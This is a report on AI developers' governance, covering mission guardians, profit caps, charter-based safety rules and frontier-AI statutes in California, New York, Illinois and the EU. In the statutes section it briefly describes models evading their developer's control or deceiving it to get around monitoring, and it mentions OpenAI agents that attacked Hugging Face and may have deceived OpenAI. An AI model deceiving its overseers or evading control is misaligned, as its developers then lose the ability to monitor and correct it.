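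| Anthropic's promise to pause | The board, after consulting the trust | 29 months |
| The end of Microsoft's rights at AGI | OpenAI and Microsoft | More than six years before the first known weakening |
| Google's reported promise to keep DeepMind's technology out of military use | Apparently Google alone | About 12 years |
| The promise in the 2018 OpenAI Charter to help a safer rival | OpenAI | Still in place after eight years |

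The middle of the table fits the idea that commitments end sooner when they are easier to change, but the top and bottom do not. xAI's benefit corporation status was part of its founding document and took a shareholder vote to remove, yet it ended first. OpenAI could at any time delete its promise to help a safer rival but has kept it, probably because the promise has never required OpenAI to give anything up.

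A company has little reason to change a commitment until it becomes a burden. Let q be the chance in any year that this happens, and a the chance that the company can then get the change approved. If both stay the same from year to year, and the company tries again only when the commitment next becomes a burden, it will last on average

1 / (q × a) years

A published policy can outlast a charter clause that is harder to change if the policy is less likely to become a burden to the company. Suppose a policy has a 10 percent chance each year of becoming a burden, and that the company can change it 90 percent of the time when it does. The policy lasts about 11 years on average. A charter clause with a 50 percent chance each year of becoming a burden, which the company can then change only 40 percent of the time, lasts five years on average.

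So lifespans alone show little about the effect of the altering rule, and six cases are too few to separate that effect from the effect of cost. The sample is also biased toward broken promises, because those make news. And companies choose where to put their commitments. If they put the ones they are least sure about in policies, those commitments would probably end sooner even if policies were as hard to change as charters.

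Comparing commitments at the same company over the same period avoids some of these problems. In the spring of 2025, OpenAI wanted more freedom in its safety framework and its corporate structure. It changed the framework on its own in April. In May, it dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control after talks with two attorneys general who could have taken it to court. The two changes also differed in other ways. Investors cared far more about the change in corporate structure, but their interest should have made OpenAI try harder to get it.

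## Do safety guardians work better when investors cannot remove them?

A rule that makes a protection hard to remove also keeps its guardians in place when they decide badly. Fried and Reiter (2026) think, in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, that most writers on AI companies have overlooked this danger. OpenAI and Anthropic take money from investors who want a return, then let mission guardians who choose their own successors decide how much of that return to give up. No company can reward guardians for results, because "benefit to humanity" is too vague to measure. If investors can't dismiss them either, the guardians are accountable only to themselves.

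The usual criticism is that guardians will do too little, because the company depends on investors, partners and staff who want growth. Fried and Reiter add that guardians may also do too much, and harm both investors and their own cause. They know of only three companies that have combined profit-seeking investors with guardians whose mission sharply conflicts with profit: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. Ben & Jerry's is the oldest case and their main evidence. (Fried has been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes they discuss.)

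### The sale of Ben & Jerry's

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and aimed for what they called a "double dip" of profit and social good. By 1999 its share price had fallen nearly 50 percent from its peak, and in 2000 the conglomerate Unilever bought it.

To get the deal, Unilever agreed to share power with an independent board. Unilever would appoint the chief executive and control finance and operations, while the board would look after the social mission and the brand. Unilever filled two of the board's 11 seats. The other nine directors elected their own successors, and Unilever could not vote them out even though it owned every share.

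The independent directors had "primary responsibility" for the company's historical social mission. The sale documents set out that mission in 11 priorities, such as sustainability and opposition to growth hormones in dairy farming. The directors could block any use of the trademark that they reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand's integrity, and they decided where the company's charitable donations went. The mission could evolve only in keeping with its history. The articles of incorporation described it as "nonpartisan".

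For two decades the directors and Unilever kept their disputes private, and the directors won some of them. The directors say that when the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, in 2008, they objected that this would violate the mission, and Unilever kept it open.

### The dispute over Israel

Since the late 1980s an Israeli businessman, Avi Zinger, had made and sold the ice cream under licence in Israel and in territories beyond its 1967 borders. From about 2014 activists pressed the board to end sales in the territories. Anuradha Mittal, who became chair in 2018, took up the issue. But Israeli law forbids companies from refusing sales based on location, so ending sales in the territories probably meant ending them in Israel too.

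In July 2021, over Unilever's objections, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, added a line saying the ice cream would stay in Israel under a different arrangement. The board told NBC it had not agreed to this.

Unilever faced most of the reaction. At least half a dozen American states ordered their pension funds to sell its securities, and New York's fund alone held $111 million of its stock. Zinger sued, and Nelson Peltz, an activist investor who was buying Unilever shares, advised the company's chief executive to end the boycott.

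In June 2022 Unilever settled with Zinger by transferring the Israeli business to him, along with the Hebrew trademarks and the right to register Arabic ones. The directors had tried to end his temporary licence, but the settlement let him sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories indefinitely.

### How the arrangement ended

The board sued Unilever the next month for giving away rights to the brand. They settled that December. Unilever promised to buy almonds from Palestinian farmers and to pay $5 million over two years to human rights groups that Mittal would choose, subject to Unilever's reasonable consent. Unilever then rejected her choices, and an arbitrator found its first refusal reasonable. The board sued again in November 2024, partly because Unilever had blocked the board's attempts to speak publicly about Israel.

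Unilever spun off its ice cream brands in December 2025 as The Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years, counting years already served, which disqualified Mittal and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, leaving only the two directors the owner had appointed. In early 2026 the former directors asked a court for permission to challenge the changes.

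Fried and Reiter describe these guardians as fully insulated from investors, yet the owner pushed them out by amending the bylaws. They reply that the move may be illegal, and that for more than four years everyone had acted as though the directors were irremovable. That is a fair answer about the damage the directors did in the meantime, but the ouster shows that their protection depended on the rule about who could change the bylaws.

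### What the case can show

The boycott failed by the directors' own standard. How much it cost investors is less clear. Unilever lost almost $10 billion of market value in a few days, but it also published disappointing results that week, and the news report that Fried and Reiter cite attributes the fall to rising commodity prices. Fried and Reiter also mention the resignation of Unilever's chief executive, which came after both a failed bid for part of the drug company GSK and Peltz's arrival on the board.

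It is also unclear whether the directors failed because Unilever couldn't dismiss them. They could make an announcement in the company's name, but Unilever controlled the money and the contracts. They might have carried out their decision if they had full control, or never announced it if they had less. Fried and Reiter also argue that the boycott was partisan and fell outside the historical mission. If so, a more precise mandate and an early court ruling might have prevented the crisis without giving Unilever the power to dismiss anyone.

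Their other example is OpenAI, whose board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. He then returned, and most of the directors left. They concede that the directors may have had reasons other than safety for dismissing him.

### Hershey and Novo Nordisk

At two larger companies, guardians and investors have got along much better. The Hershey Trust has about 80 percent of the votes at the chocolate maker Hershey and chooses the company's whole board. The Novo Nordisk Foundation appoints most of the directors of the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk.

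Fried and Reiter explain that neither mission competes with profit. Hershey's trustees must keep funding a school and its pupils, so they mostly want what other shareholders want. The Novo Nordisk Foundation needs the company's profits to pay for medical research and humanitarian work. It also aims to give the company a stable base, which it does by keeping control. OpenAI's nonprofit, by contrast, may have to stop a very profitable model, so Fried and Reiter think OpenAI's investors should take little comfort from either company.

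The comparison also weakens their case against insulation, because outside investors can't dismiss the guardians at Hershey or Novo Nordisk either.

| Company | Can investors remove the guardians? | Does the mission sharply conflict with profit? | Public crisis between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hershey | No | No | None of this kind |
| Novo Nordisk | No | No | None of this kind |
| Ben & Jerry's | Apparently not, until the owner changed the bylaws in 2025 | Yes | 2021, after 21 years |
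| OpenAI | No | Yes | 2023, after less than five years |
| Anthropic | Reportedly, by a supermajority | Yes | None by May 2026 |

Only Anthropic has both a sharp conflict and guardians whom investors can remove. Fried and Reiter are confident that its removal clause makes a crisis much less likely, although they admit they don't know why it has avoided one so far.

A rough calculation shows how little Anthropic's record can prove. Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI had two crises in about 26 years, counting each company's years up to its crisis. That is about a 7.7 percent chance a year. If Anthropic's trust faced the same risk, its chance of getting through its first three years without a crisis would be

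(1 − 2/26)³ ≈ 0.79

So Anthropic would probably have had a quiet start even if the clause made no difference.

### When investors would use the power

The argument for a removal clause therefore depends more on incentives than on the record. Fried and Reiter expect that directors who fear removal will avoid steps that nearly all investors strongly oppose. They also expect investors to leave the guardians alone when humanity is really in danger, because investors don't want a disaster or fear public criticism and government intervention. If they are right, investors would use the clause mainly against unreasonable guardians.

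This is plausible when the danger is obvious, but less so when a disaster is fairly unlikely and expensive to avoid. Suppose investors would gain $20 billion from releasing a model now instead of testing it for another year. An accident that testing would have prevented would cost them $100 billion and everyone else $1 trillion.

| Chance of the accident | Expected cost to investors | Expected cost to everyone, including investors | What investors prefer | What is best overall |
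|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | $1 billion | $11 billion | Release | Release |
| 10 percent | $10 billion | $110 billion | Release | Test |
| 30 percent | $30 billion | $330 billion | Test | Test |

If the chance of an accident is 1 percent, a removal clause can correct guardians who are too cautious. If it is 30 percent, investors have no reason to use the clause. But at 10 percent, the guardians are right to insist on testing, and investors would gain $10 billion by replacing them. On these numbers, this conflict arises when the chance is between about 2 and 20 percent. A company that thought the chance was above that range would have little need for a guardian to stop it.

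A high voting threshold makes it harder for investors to remove guardians, but guardians may give in to investors before anyone calls a vote, so a removal clause can weaken them even if investors never use it.

Fried and Reiter focus mainly on investors. They accept that a removal clause makes guardians less able to protect society, but say they do not know whether OpenAI's irremovable guardians are good for society. They doubt that guardians at one or two companies can achieve much, since rivals without guardians would pursue any profitable projects those guardians blocked.

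The Not For Private Gain campaign has made the main public defence of insulated guardians. Weiss recounts in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* that the campaign wanted OpenAI's nonprofit to keep direct control of management, because the controlling shareholder of a PBC can replace directors but can't tell them what to decide. It also wanted state attorneys general to keep supervising the nonprofit. This supervision partly answers the complaint that guardians are accountable to nobody, because a public official would hold them to account in place of investors. However, Fried and Reiter doubt that attorneys general have the will, the means or the political influence to supervise well.

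### Power without votes

Weiss thinks this debate gives too much weight to formal control. Start-ups need new money every year or two, and an investor who refuses to provide more also makes other investors suspicious. Big technology companies supply computing power and training data as well as money. In 2023, deals that included corporate investors accounted for 89.7 percent of the capital invested in generative AI start-ups. Founders and staff can threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did.

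Weiss uses a numerical example to show why even a guardian who cares only about society might give in to an investor. A start-up has a product whose net value to society is V, and a safety feature would raise that value by 10. The investor threatens to stop all funding unless the start-up releases the product immediately, without the feature. If the start-up closes, the product's value is zero.

| V without the feature | Guardian's choice with no threat | Guardian's choice under threat | Loss to society |
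|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | Never release it | Let the company close | 0 |
| −5 | Add the feature and release, for a value of 5 | Let the company close | 5 |
| 5 | Add the feature and release, for a value of 15 | Release without the feature, for a value of 5 | 10 |

When V is 5, the guardian is right to give in, because a useful product that lacks a safety feature is better than no product. Only a guardian Weiss would call a "fundamentalist" would refuse, and such a guardian would also block products that do more good than harm.

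But the threat to close the company works only if the investor is willing to carry it out. Closing would wipe out the investor's stake, while the safety feature would only make the product somewhat less profitable. An investor who expects the guardian to refuse to give in will usually do better to pay for the feature. A guardian with a reputation for stubbornness can therefore get the feature built without any company closing.

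Formal power matters because a guardian whom investors can't dismiss can more easily resist them. If investors have a removal clause, they can replace the guardian instead of threatening the whole company, and they lose much less by doing so.

### What guardians know

Guardians also have to recognise danger. Weiss distinguishes the harm that decision-makers cause by putting their own interests first from the harm they cause through honest mistakes. Guardians without shares should cause less of the first kind but may cause more of the second, because outside directors lack the founders' years of experience with the technology. A guardian who distrusts the founders may block a product that they correctly say is safe.

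How much this matters depends on the product. If an AI system chooses targets for nuclear missiles, anyone can see that losing control of it would be catastrophic. Whether it will obey is harder to judge, and the founders are best placed to do so. A system that picks songs may be easy to understand technically, but its effects on culture are hard to predict, and the founders have no special advantage in predicting them.

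Weiss's argument fits a small start-up better than a large AI developer, where the chief executive also relies on reports from staff who test the models. Guardians could narrow the information gap by hiring their own experts. *Not For Private Gain* found no public evidence that OpenAI's nonprofit had done so.

### Profit caps and strategic investors

Weiss is just as sceptical of profit caps. Corporate investors often want early access to technology or new customers for their cloud services, and a cap on dividends doesn't limit those benefits. Weiss cites a survey of 79 corporate venture funds in which only 11 percent put financial goals ahead of strategic ones. A shareholder that also sells to the company can profit from those sales, too.

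A cap on returns can even lead an investor to oppose a safety feature. Suppose two investors each own half of a company worth $100 million, and one of them can receive at most $50 million. The feature is equally likely to raise the company's value to $120 million or lower it to $90 million.

- Uncapped investor: 0.5 × $60 million + 0.5 × $45 million = $52.5 million, a gain of $2.5 million
- Capped investor: 0.5 × $50 million + 0.5 × $45 million = $47.5 million, a loss of $2.5 million

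The investor whose returns are capped opposes a feature that would benefit both the company and the public, because the cap removes the investor's gain but not the loss.

This depends on the feature being a financial gamble, but many safety measures are more like insurance. Suppose instead that the company has a 10 percent chance of an accident that would leave it worth $10 million, and is otherwise worth $110 million. A $2 million safety measure would prevent the accident. With it, the uncapped investor gains $4 million on average, while the capped one gains $4.5 million. Caps therefore encourage some kinds of safety spending and discourage others.

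### What ordinary companies can already do

Weiss also argues that directors who care about safety don't need a special kind of company. Accidents lead to lawsuits, bad publicity and regulation, so directors of an ordinary corporation can defend safety spending as good for shareholders in the long run, and courts rarely second-guess them. Venture capitalists seldom sue founders, because other founders might then avoid them. Investors who want to hold directors to a safety promise can negotiate a veto in the charter or a contract.

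This shows that the law permits directors to be cautious but leaves them equally free to move fast. The point about reputation also applies mainly to private start-ups, because many shareholders in listed companies don't need founders to like them. According to Weiss, the law gives less protection to directors who openly sacrifice shareholders' money for the public's sake, which is when PBC status helps most.

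Weiss expects unusual structures to have drawbacks. Investors who can't control when a company is sold may pay less for its shares. Founders may not work as hard if guardians can replace them, and employees may prefer a rival whose shares have no profit cap. Slower progress would also deprive the public of useful products. Even the relatively mild step of becoming a PBC is rare. From 2013 to 2019, investors made 707 investments in Delaware PBCs, while venture capitalists made about 50,000 investments overall.

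Weiss accepts that famous founders can avoid most of these costs. Anthropic's first big funding round, in 2021, raised $124 million when the median for that stage was $11 million. Fried and Reiter note that it raised another $30 billion in February 2026 with the trust in place. The costs may still be too high for a typical start-up, but the models that worry people most come from a few companies that investors are eager to fund.

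### Policies that shareholders could enforce

If guardians are unreliable, a company could instead write specific safety rules into its charter or bylaws and let shareholders enforce them. Dhruv Aggarwal, a law professor at Northwestern University, proposes this for companies in general in *Self-Binding Corporations*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. Google's 11-page charter, for example, contains nothing about privacy. If it set out specific privacy practices, shareholders could sue the company or its executives for breaking them. Delaware's oversight doctrine currently requires only compliance with existing law, however weak that law is.

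Aggarwal thinks the idea needs no change in Delaware law. Managers would resist clauses that give shareholders new grounds to sue, so he looks to large institutional investors to press for them. Companies could limit frivolous lawsuits by choosing only policies that matter to their business.

An AI developer's charter could require outside experts to test every new model before release. If the company was about to skip the test, a shareholder could ask the Court of Chancery to stop the release. That would be the most useful remedy, because a court can't undo the harm once people have misused a model. After a release, shareholders could seek damages from the directors on the company's behalf, but any money would go to the company, not to the model's victims.

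Most shareholders would have little reason to sue before an accident happens. Suppose the company earns an extra $400 million by skipping the test. An investor with 1 percent of the shares gains $4 million from the breach, and suing to stop it would mean paying lawyers and giving up that gain. If an accident later reduces the company's value by $10 billion, the same investor loses $100 million and may well sue, but the harm has already happened. Aggarwal's privacy example has the same limit, since it concerns breaches that have cost Google's shareholders billions in court judgments.

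An advocacy group could buy a few shares in a listed developer and sue earlier. The minimum stake for suing a PBC applies to lawsuits over the duty to balance interests, so it should not prevent one over a specific testing rule.

The company could also repeal the rule before breaking it. The *Texas Law Review* article *Should Corporations Have a Purpose?* agrees that charter provisions could legally restrain a company, but finds that few companies have used them this way. By default, the board and shareholders can delete such a clause as easily as they added it, and a bylaw is usually even easier to repeal. Institutional investors would mostly support policies that make the company more valuable, so they probably wouldn't support a safety rule that protects the public at shareholders' expense.

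A company could make such a rule last longer by requiring a mission guardian's consent to repeal it. A precise rule would give the guardian a clearer mandate than the Ben & Jerry's directors had. If the guardian also held a share that carried the right to sue, it could enforce the rule before a release without worrying about lost profits.

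## Which AI safety protections does statute already make mandatory?

A testing requirement set by statute binds a company even if its shareholders repeal the testing rule in its charter. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union now have laws aimed at the developers of the most capable AI models. These laws make a few protections mandatory, but mostly they require developers to publish and follow safety rules that each developer chooses for itself.

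### Whom the laws cover

The three American laws share much of their wording. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53) came first, in 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment moved the law closer to California's and defined large developers by revenue instead of computing power, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. Illinois followed with SB 315, which its governor signed in July 2026.

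All three laws apply to "frontier" models, meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, including any later fine-tuning. Most duties fall only on large developers, which had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The laws address catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion of property damage. Only some kinds of incident count, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

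The EU AI Act (2024) sets separate duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American threshold.

| Law | In force | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
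| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Illinois's SB 315 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | The same as New York |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 | 3 percent of yearly worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more |

The American fines are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine would equal 0.25% of the extra $400 million that the developer in the earlier example earned by skipping a test. In the EU, a developer with €20 billion in yearly turnover could be fined up to €600 million.

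### Mandatory rules, defaults, menus and disclosure

Many of the provisions are disclosure rules, which make a company publish information about its choices but leave the choices to the company.

| Provision | Where | Kind of rule | What the developer still decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | All three states | Disclosure | What the framework contains |
| Follow that framework | All three states | Mandatory | How much to promise in it |
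| Publish a report with each new model | All three states | Disclosure | Which risks to test for, and how |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | All three states | Default of every three months | Another reasonable schedule |
| Report critical safety incidents | All three states | Mandatory | Nothing |
| Leave staff free to report dangers to the authorities | California and Illinois | Mandatory | Nothing |
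| Pay for a yearly independent audit | Illinois | Mandatory | Which qualified auditor to hire |
| Name the company's main owners | New York and Illinois | Disclosure | Nothing |
| Meet an approved federal standard instead | All three states | Menu | Whether to use it |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks | EU | Mandatory | Which methods to use |
| Sign the Code of Practice | EU | Menu | Whether to sign, and which chapters |

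### A framework that the developer writes

SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a "frontier AI framework", a statutory version of the safety frameworks that developers already had. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including how it decides that a model is dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it handles risks from models it uses only internally.

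The statute sets no minimum standard for any of these. One developer could treat a model as dangerous once it gives a novice some help with a biological weapon, while another could wait until the model can guide a novice through the whole process, and both would have described a threshold. The framework must also cover the use of outside assessors, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) points out that in California and New York developers only describe their own policy on this.

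California's law adds a penalty for developers that break their own safety frameworks. Before 2026, a developer that ignored its safety policy risked mainly embarrassment, unless it had misled people about it. The state's attorney general can now seek a fine even if nobody was misled.

But the same penalty gives developers a reason to promise less. Suppose one company promises in its framework never to release a model until outside experts have approved the safeguards, and another promises only to consider outside advice where appropriate. If both release a model without consulting anyone, only the first has clearly broken its framework, so its lawyers will probably suggest the second company's wording for the next version.

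SB 53 limits this a little by banning materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it, so the second company could not advertise strict outside checks that it doesn't carry out. But the ban doesn't cover statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and it doesn't make a vague framework more specific.

A developer may also keep its voluntary policy separate from the document it writes for regulators, as OpenAI does. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risks, which seems broad enough to cover both documents. A company could still argue that the law requires it to follow only the one it published as its framework.

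### Thirty days to explain a change

If a large developer makes a material change to its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. New York and Illinois copied this rule. This statutory altering rule is easy to satisfy. The developer needs nobody's consent, and the statute doesn't specify whether the board, the chief executive or someone more junior must approve the change.

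The deadline for publishing a change falls after the change is made, so outsiders may learn of it too late. On 1 March, a developer could delete a promise to wait for outside tests, then release a model on 2 March and publish its reasons for the deletion on 31 March. The statute does not address whether the old promise still binds the company during that month. By contrast, OpenAI agreed with California to give 21 days' notice before it changes its mission.

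The justification also doesn't have to convince anyone. "Our competitors have released similar models" would probably be enough if it were true. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it explained the change the same day, which is more than this rule requires.

Still, the rule makes it much harder for a developer to weaken a framework quietly, as xAI did with its benefit corporation status. Journalists and regulators can compare two dated versions and read the company's explanation. If a developer keeps giving weak reasons, it creates a public record that a court or legislature could use later.

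The laws contain one true default, which is how often large developers report to the state. They must send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, unless they choose another reasonable schedule. In California, a developer can switch to yearly reports by telling the state in writing, and the change stands unless the state objects that a year is unreasonable. Under the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the state office must first agree to the new schedule, and Illinois also requires its agency's agreement.

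### Contract terms that the law forbids

The clearest mandatory rule protects whistleblowers. In California, a frontier developer may not make or enforce any contract or policy that prevents a covered employee from reporting certain dangers or violations to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager with the power to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53.

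The ban covers a confidentiality agreement that makes no exception for such reports, and a company policy that forbids staff from contacting the attorney general without the legal department's permission. An employer can't avoid the ban by offering more money or shares in return for silence. Otherwise, both sides might agree to such a deal at the expense of people outside the company.

The protection applies only to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who works on advertising has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. It also doesn't cover reports to journalists or the public. OpenAI's old exit agreements would break the law if they stopped a covered employee from reporting to the attorney general, but a ban on criticising the company in a newspaper might be lawful.

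California lets employees sue over retaliation themselves, while only the attorney general can seek fines under the framework rules. An employee who sues must show that speaking up more likely than not contributed to how the company treated them. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have treated them the same way anyway. If the employee wins, the court can order the company to pay their legal fees.

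Large developers must also set up an anonymous channel for internal reports, send monthly updates to each person who reports, and share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. A director whom an employee accuses in a report doesn't receive it. Because of the quarterly sharing, part-time directors would hear about a serious warning even if the chief executive wanted to keep it quiet.

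Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) forbids the same contract terms. New York's act has no whistleblower section, so staff there depend on other laws. The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It also protects former workers and bars employers from using any agreement to waive its protections.

### Incident reports

Developers also cannot negotiate the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident. California gives them 15 days from discovering it. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours from when they know enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened. All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

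The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. It covers four things:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, if this results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true
- loss of control of a model, if this causes death or injury
- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

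If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of a leading model, the developer would not have to report the theft under these rules unless it led to death, injury or a catastrophe. By then the report would do little to prevent harm. SB 53's whistleblower chapter uses a wider definition that also covers thefts that damage property.

The fourth category can cover an incident that hurt nobody. It excludes deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", which makes sense because researchers who test whether a model will deceive them expect it to do so sometimes.

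Developers may eventually be able to comply with state reporting rules by following a federal standard instead. The states can approve a federal standard that is at least roughly as strict as their own, but a developer that chooses it and fails to meet it still breaks state law. New York would also require copies of the reports, and Illinois would accept only a federal standard that includes independent audits. The option was of little use in July 2026, when Latham & Watkins could identify only a voluntary federal review of new models.

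### Illinois's audits

Illinois went further than the other two states by requiring outside audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). From 1 January 2028, every large developer must hire an independent auditor each year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the audit's result. The auditor must have experience employing or working with experts in frontier model safety.

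The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents that the public sees only in part. To protect its secrets, the developer may require the auditor to read these documents on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

The audit covers compliance with the law, not the safety of the model. The auditor checks whether the developer published the required documents, followed its own framework and gave the people in charge of safety enough authority. A developer that misses a single test under a demanding framework could therefore fail an audit that a developer carefully following a weak framework could pass. Audits strengthen the duty to follow a framework but do not reduce the incentive to write a vague one.

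The developer also chooses and pays its auditor, who may want to be rehired next year, and the rule against payment for results doesn't remove that incentive. Qualified auditors may also be scarce. Latham & Watkins expects that financial auditors will often lack knowledge of AI safety and that AI safety researchers will often lack experience with formal audits.

The developer must give the attorney general access to the auditor's report on request, but may first redact trade secrets and certain other material. The auditor, who has read the unredacted report, may be the best check on excessive redaction.

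### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU has added a menu rule to a mandatory one. The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties are broad, so in July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that sets out one way to meet them. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

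The Commission's list of signatories, published in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and called the copyright provisions an overreach.

Signing the Code makes enforcement more predictable for a company. The Commission says it will focus on whether signatories follow the Code, and it may count their commitments in their favour when it sets a fine. A company that refuses to sign has to show by other adequate means that it complies with the Act, and can expect more requests for information. Meta refused, so it has more freedom in how it complies, but the Act's duties still apply to it.

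This probably explains why take-up of the Code was so much higher than take-up of PBC status, which is also optional. The PBC statute imposes duties only on corporations that opt in, so founders have to want the extra duties. A developer that doesn't sign the Code still has nearly all of the same duties, but loses a ready-made way to meet them. The comparison is rough, because the companies that signed are few and prominent, and several already had safety frameworks similar to what the Code required.

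xAI's signature is weak evidence of a commitment to safety, because the chapter the company signed mostly covers risks that the Act already required it to manage. Its choice does suggest that letting companies sign chapters separately can attract one that would have refused to sign them all.

The Code is stricter than SB 53 about changes to a framework. Signatories must give the Commission's AI Office their updated framework within five business days of confirming it, with a record of what changed and why. The AI Office sees the whole text, whereas SB 53 lets developers redact what they publish. But the public may see less under the Code, which only requires signatories to publish summaries where these are necessary to reduce systemic risks.

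### Boards and purpose clauses

None of these laws determines who elects a developer's directors, what vote it takes to change the purpose clause, or whether investors can remove a mission guardian. Anthropic could end its trust, and OpenAI could drop the rule that its directors ignore profit on safety questions, without breaking any of the four laws. Charters, contracts, corporate law and charity law would still require the approvals described earlier.

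Some statutory provisions come close to making a company's own safety commitments mandatory. A developer's framework must describe the internal governance that ensures the company follows it. If the framework requires a trust to approve certain risk reports, the duty to follow the framework would make that approval a legal requirement. Removing the trust's role would then probably be a material change, which the company would have to publish and explain but could still make on its own.

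New York and Illinois also require large developers to file an ownership statement. A private company must list everyone who holds a stake of at least 5 percent or held one in the past five years. A publicly traded company must list only holders of 50 percent or more.

OpenAI is still private, so it would have to name both its nonprofit and Microsoft if their stakes remain near the 2025 level. Anthropic's founders have a majority of the general vote but only about a tenth of the shares. The statutes don't specify whether votes count as an "interest" in the developer. If votes don't count, Anthropic might have nobody to list.

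### Enforcement so far

Only two of the four laws have been enforceable by fines in 2026. New York's and Illinois's laws do not take effect until January 2027, and the European Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026. The Commission can now also require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. None of the three state laws lets an official do this on safety grounds.

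California's suit against OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face relied on much older kinds of claim than those SB 53 created. The attack shows how narrowly SB 53 defines an incident. If the attack killed or injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion of damage, only the fourth category of incident, a model that deceives its developer, could apply. Lawyers could argue over whether the agents deceived OpenAI and whether this showed a higher risk of catastrophe. They could also disagree about the exception for evaluations, because OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills, not their honesty.

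The public can't yet tell how often developers report incidents. California exempts the reports from its public records law, and the state's first anonymised summary is not due until 2027. That summary will leave out anything that would reveal trade secrets or weaken a developer's cybersecurity.

### Federal attempts to override state law

Congress can override state laws, which lawyers call preemption, and SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law preempts it. By late November 2026, however, the main federal attempts at preemption were an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement, none of them a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

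In December 2025, President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. According to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*, the Justice Department told staff in January that it was creating the task force, which would argue, among other things, that some state laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argues that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws.

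Colorado's 2024 law, which aimed to prevent AI systems from discriminating, became an early test. It was the only state law that the order had singled out, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). xAI sued in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* reports that the department alleged the law itself compelled discrimination, violating the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. That argument would be hard to use against SB 53, which has no comparable rules.

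No court ruled on it, because Colorado replaced the law in May with one based mainly on notices. EPIC said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Companies bound by a mandatory rule can still sue or lobby to change it, and in this case the state gave way.

The Federal Trade Commission took a different approach in July, when it asked for comments on a policy statement. Its theory is that federal law already overrides a state law like Colorado's to the extent they conflict. EPIC replied that the agency has no power to preempt state law.

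A preemption statute from Congress would have much firmer legal authority than any of these. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have preempted state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Its wording could have covered three state laws on frontier developers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

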